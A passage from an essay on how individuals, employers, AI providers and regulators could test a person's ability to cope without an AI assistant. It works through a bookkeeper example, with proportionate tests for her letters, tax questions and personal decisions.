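If the bookkeeper runs the trial herself, she can stop it as soon as it goes badly. But she would like a good result, so she may choose a quiet week in August. The ECB advises that someone else should verify a plan, and she could likewise ask a colleague to choose the week and look over the results.

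An employer can adjust deadlines for a trial and has good reason to prepare for an outage. Hunter and colleagues suggest that insurers might also charge less to organizations that run drills. But a firm that expects ten tax returns a week may not want to learn that its staff can finish only five without AI. Employees who think they could lose their jobs over a poor result have reason to hide their difficulties. Atlassian advises managers to present its two-day exercise as a chance to learn, and tells staff that slips are fine. When Atlassian ran the exercise itself, nearly one in four people reached for AI without thinking on the day they were supposed to avoid it. They might not have admitted this in a performance review. Atlassian also sells an AI assistant, so it has some interest in an exercise that ends with teams agreeing on how to use AI rather than whether to use it.

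Providers have the best records of use and could block an account in seconds. They also gain most from a low floor, and a provider that withdrew its service from unsuspecting customers would be experimenting on them. A better option is for providers to offer a pause button that blocks the assistant for a period the user chooses, preserves stored context, and lets the user download a record of their use before and after the pause. This would cost the provider little, though it might lose some customers who find they prefer to do without the assistant.

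Regulators don't profit from subscriptions, but they couldn't test millions of private users without intruding on their lives. In finance, regulators require firms to plan and test, then check that the firms have done so. They could similarly require providers of consumer assistants to offer a pause and a usable export, and let each user decide whether to take the test.

### How much to demand

In the invented figures, a four-week trial covering all the bookkeeper's client work would cost her $1,000 in lost income, as much as leaving would. Demanding that of everyone for every use would be unreasonable. Under the principle of proportionality in European financial law, the effort required depends on the scale and importance of the dependence. The effort put into an exit test could likewise depend on how much harm would follow if the assistant failed or disappeared, and on what else protects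 the person.

| | Good protections | Weak protections |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | No test | A review on paper |
| High stakes | A review on paper and a sample of unaided work | A full trial, if it is safe |

Protections for a user include a competing assistant she could switch to, a colleague who checks her work, or guaranteed access to her current assistant. Even if her access is secure, her ability to judge what she values needs a separate test.

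Her *letters* hardly need a test, since she can correct a clumsy reminder with a phone call and several other assistants could write them. An hour a year, at a cost of $40, would be enough to download her records, check that the list of late payers exists somewhere else, and try one letter with a competitor to confirm that she could move.

*Tax questions* need a more careful test, because her mistakes would harm her clients. Another assistant is only a partial safeguard, since it may give the same wrong answer. In June, well away from the filing deadline, she could answer questions from old returns using official guidance but no AI, and a colleague could mark her answers. "I need to ask someone about this" should count as correct if she has someone to ask. The test needs a reasonably large number of questions. If the pass mark is 90% and her true accuracy is 80%, she would still pass a ten-question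 test almost four times in ten, but a thirty-question test only about one time in eight. The colleague could also plant a few wrong answers among the assistant's replies to see whether she notices. If she does badly and has nobody to ask, she should arrange a regular reviewer or take a course before the next filing season, and she can keep using the assistant in the meantime.

*Personal decisions* are different because nobody can grade them. When she wonders whether to forgive her sister's debt, she needs to be able to form her own view. For a month, she could make such decisions without AI, talking to friends if she likes, and write down what she decided and why. A week later, she would note whether she still recognized the reasons as hers. She would also record whether she decided in time and how anxious she was while deciding, but not whether her sister was pleased. If a month seems too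 much, she could keep using the assistant but write down her own opinion before asking for its advice. If she couldn't write one until the assistant had answered, that would be a reason for concern, even if she could switch to other providers.
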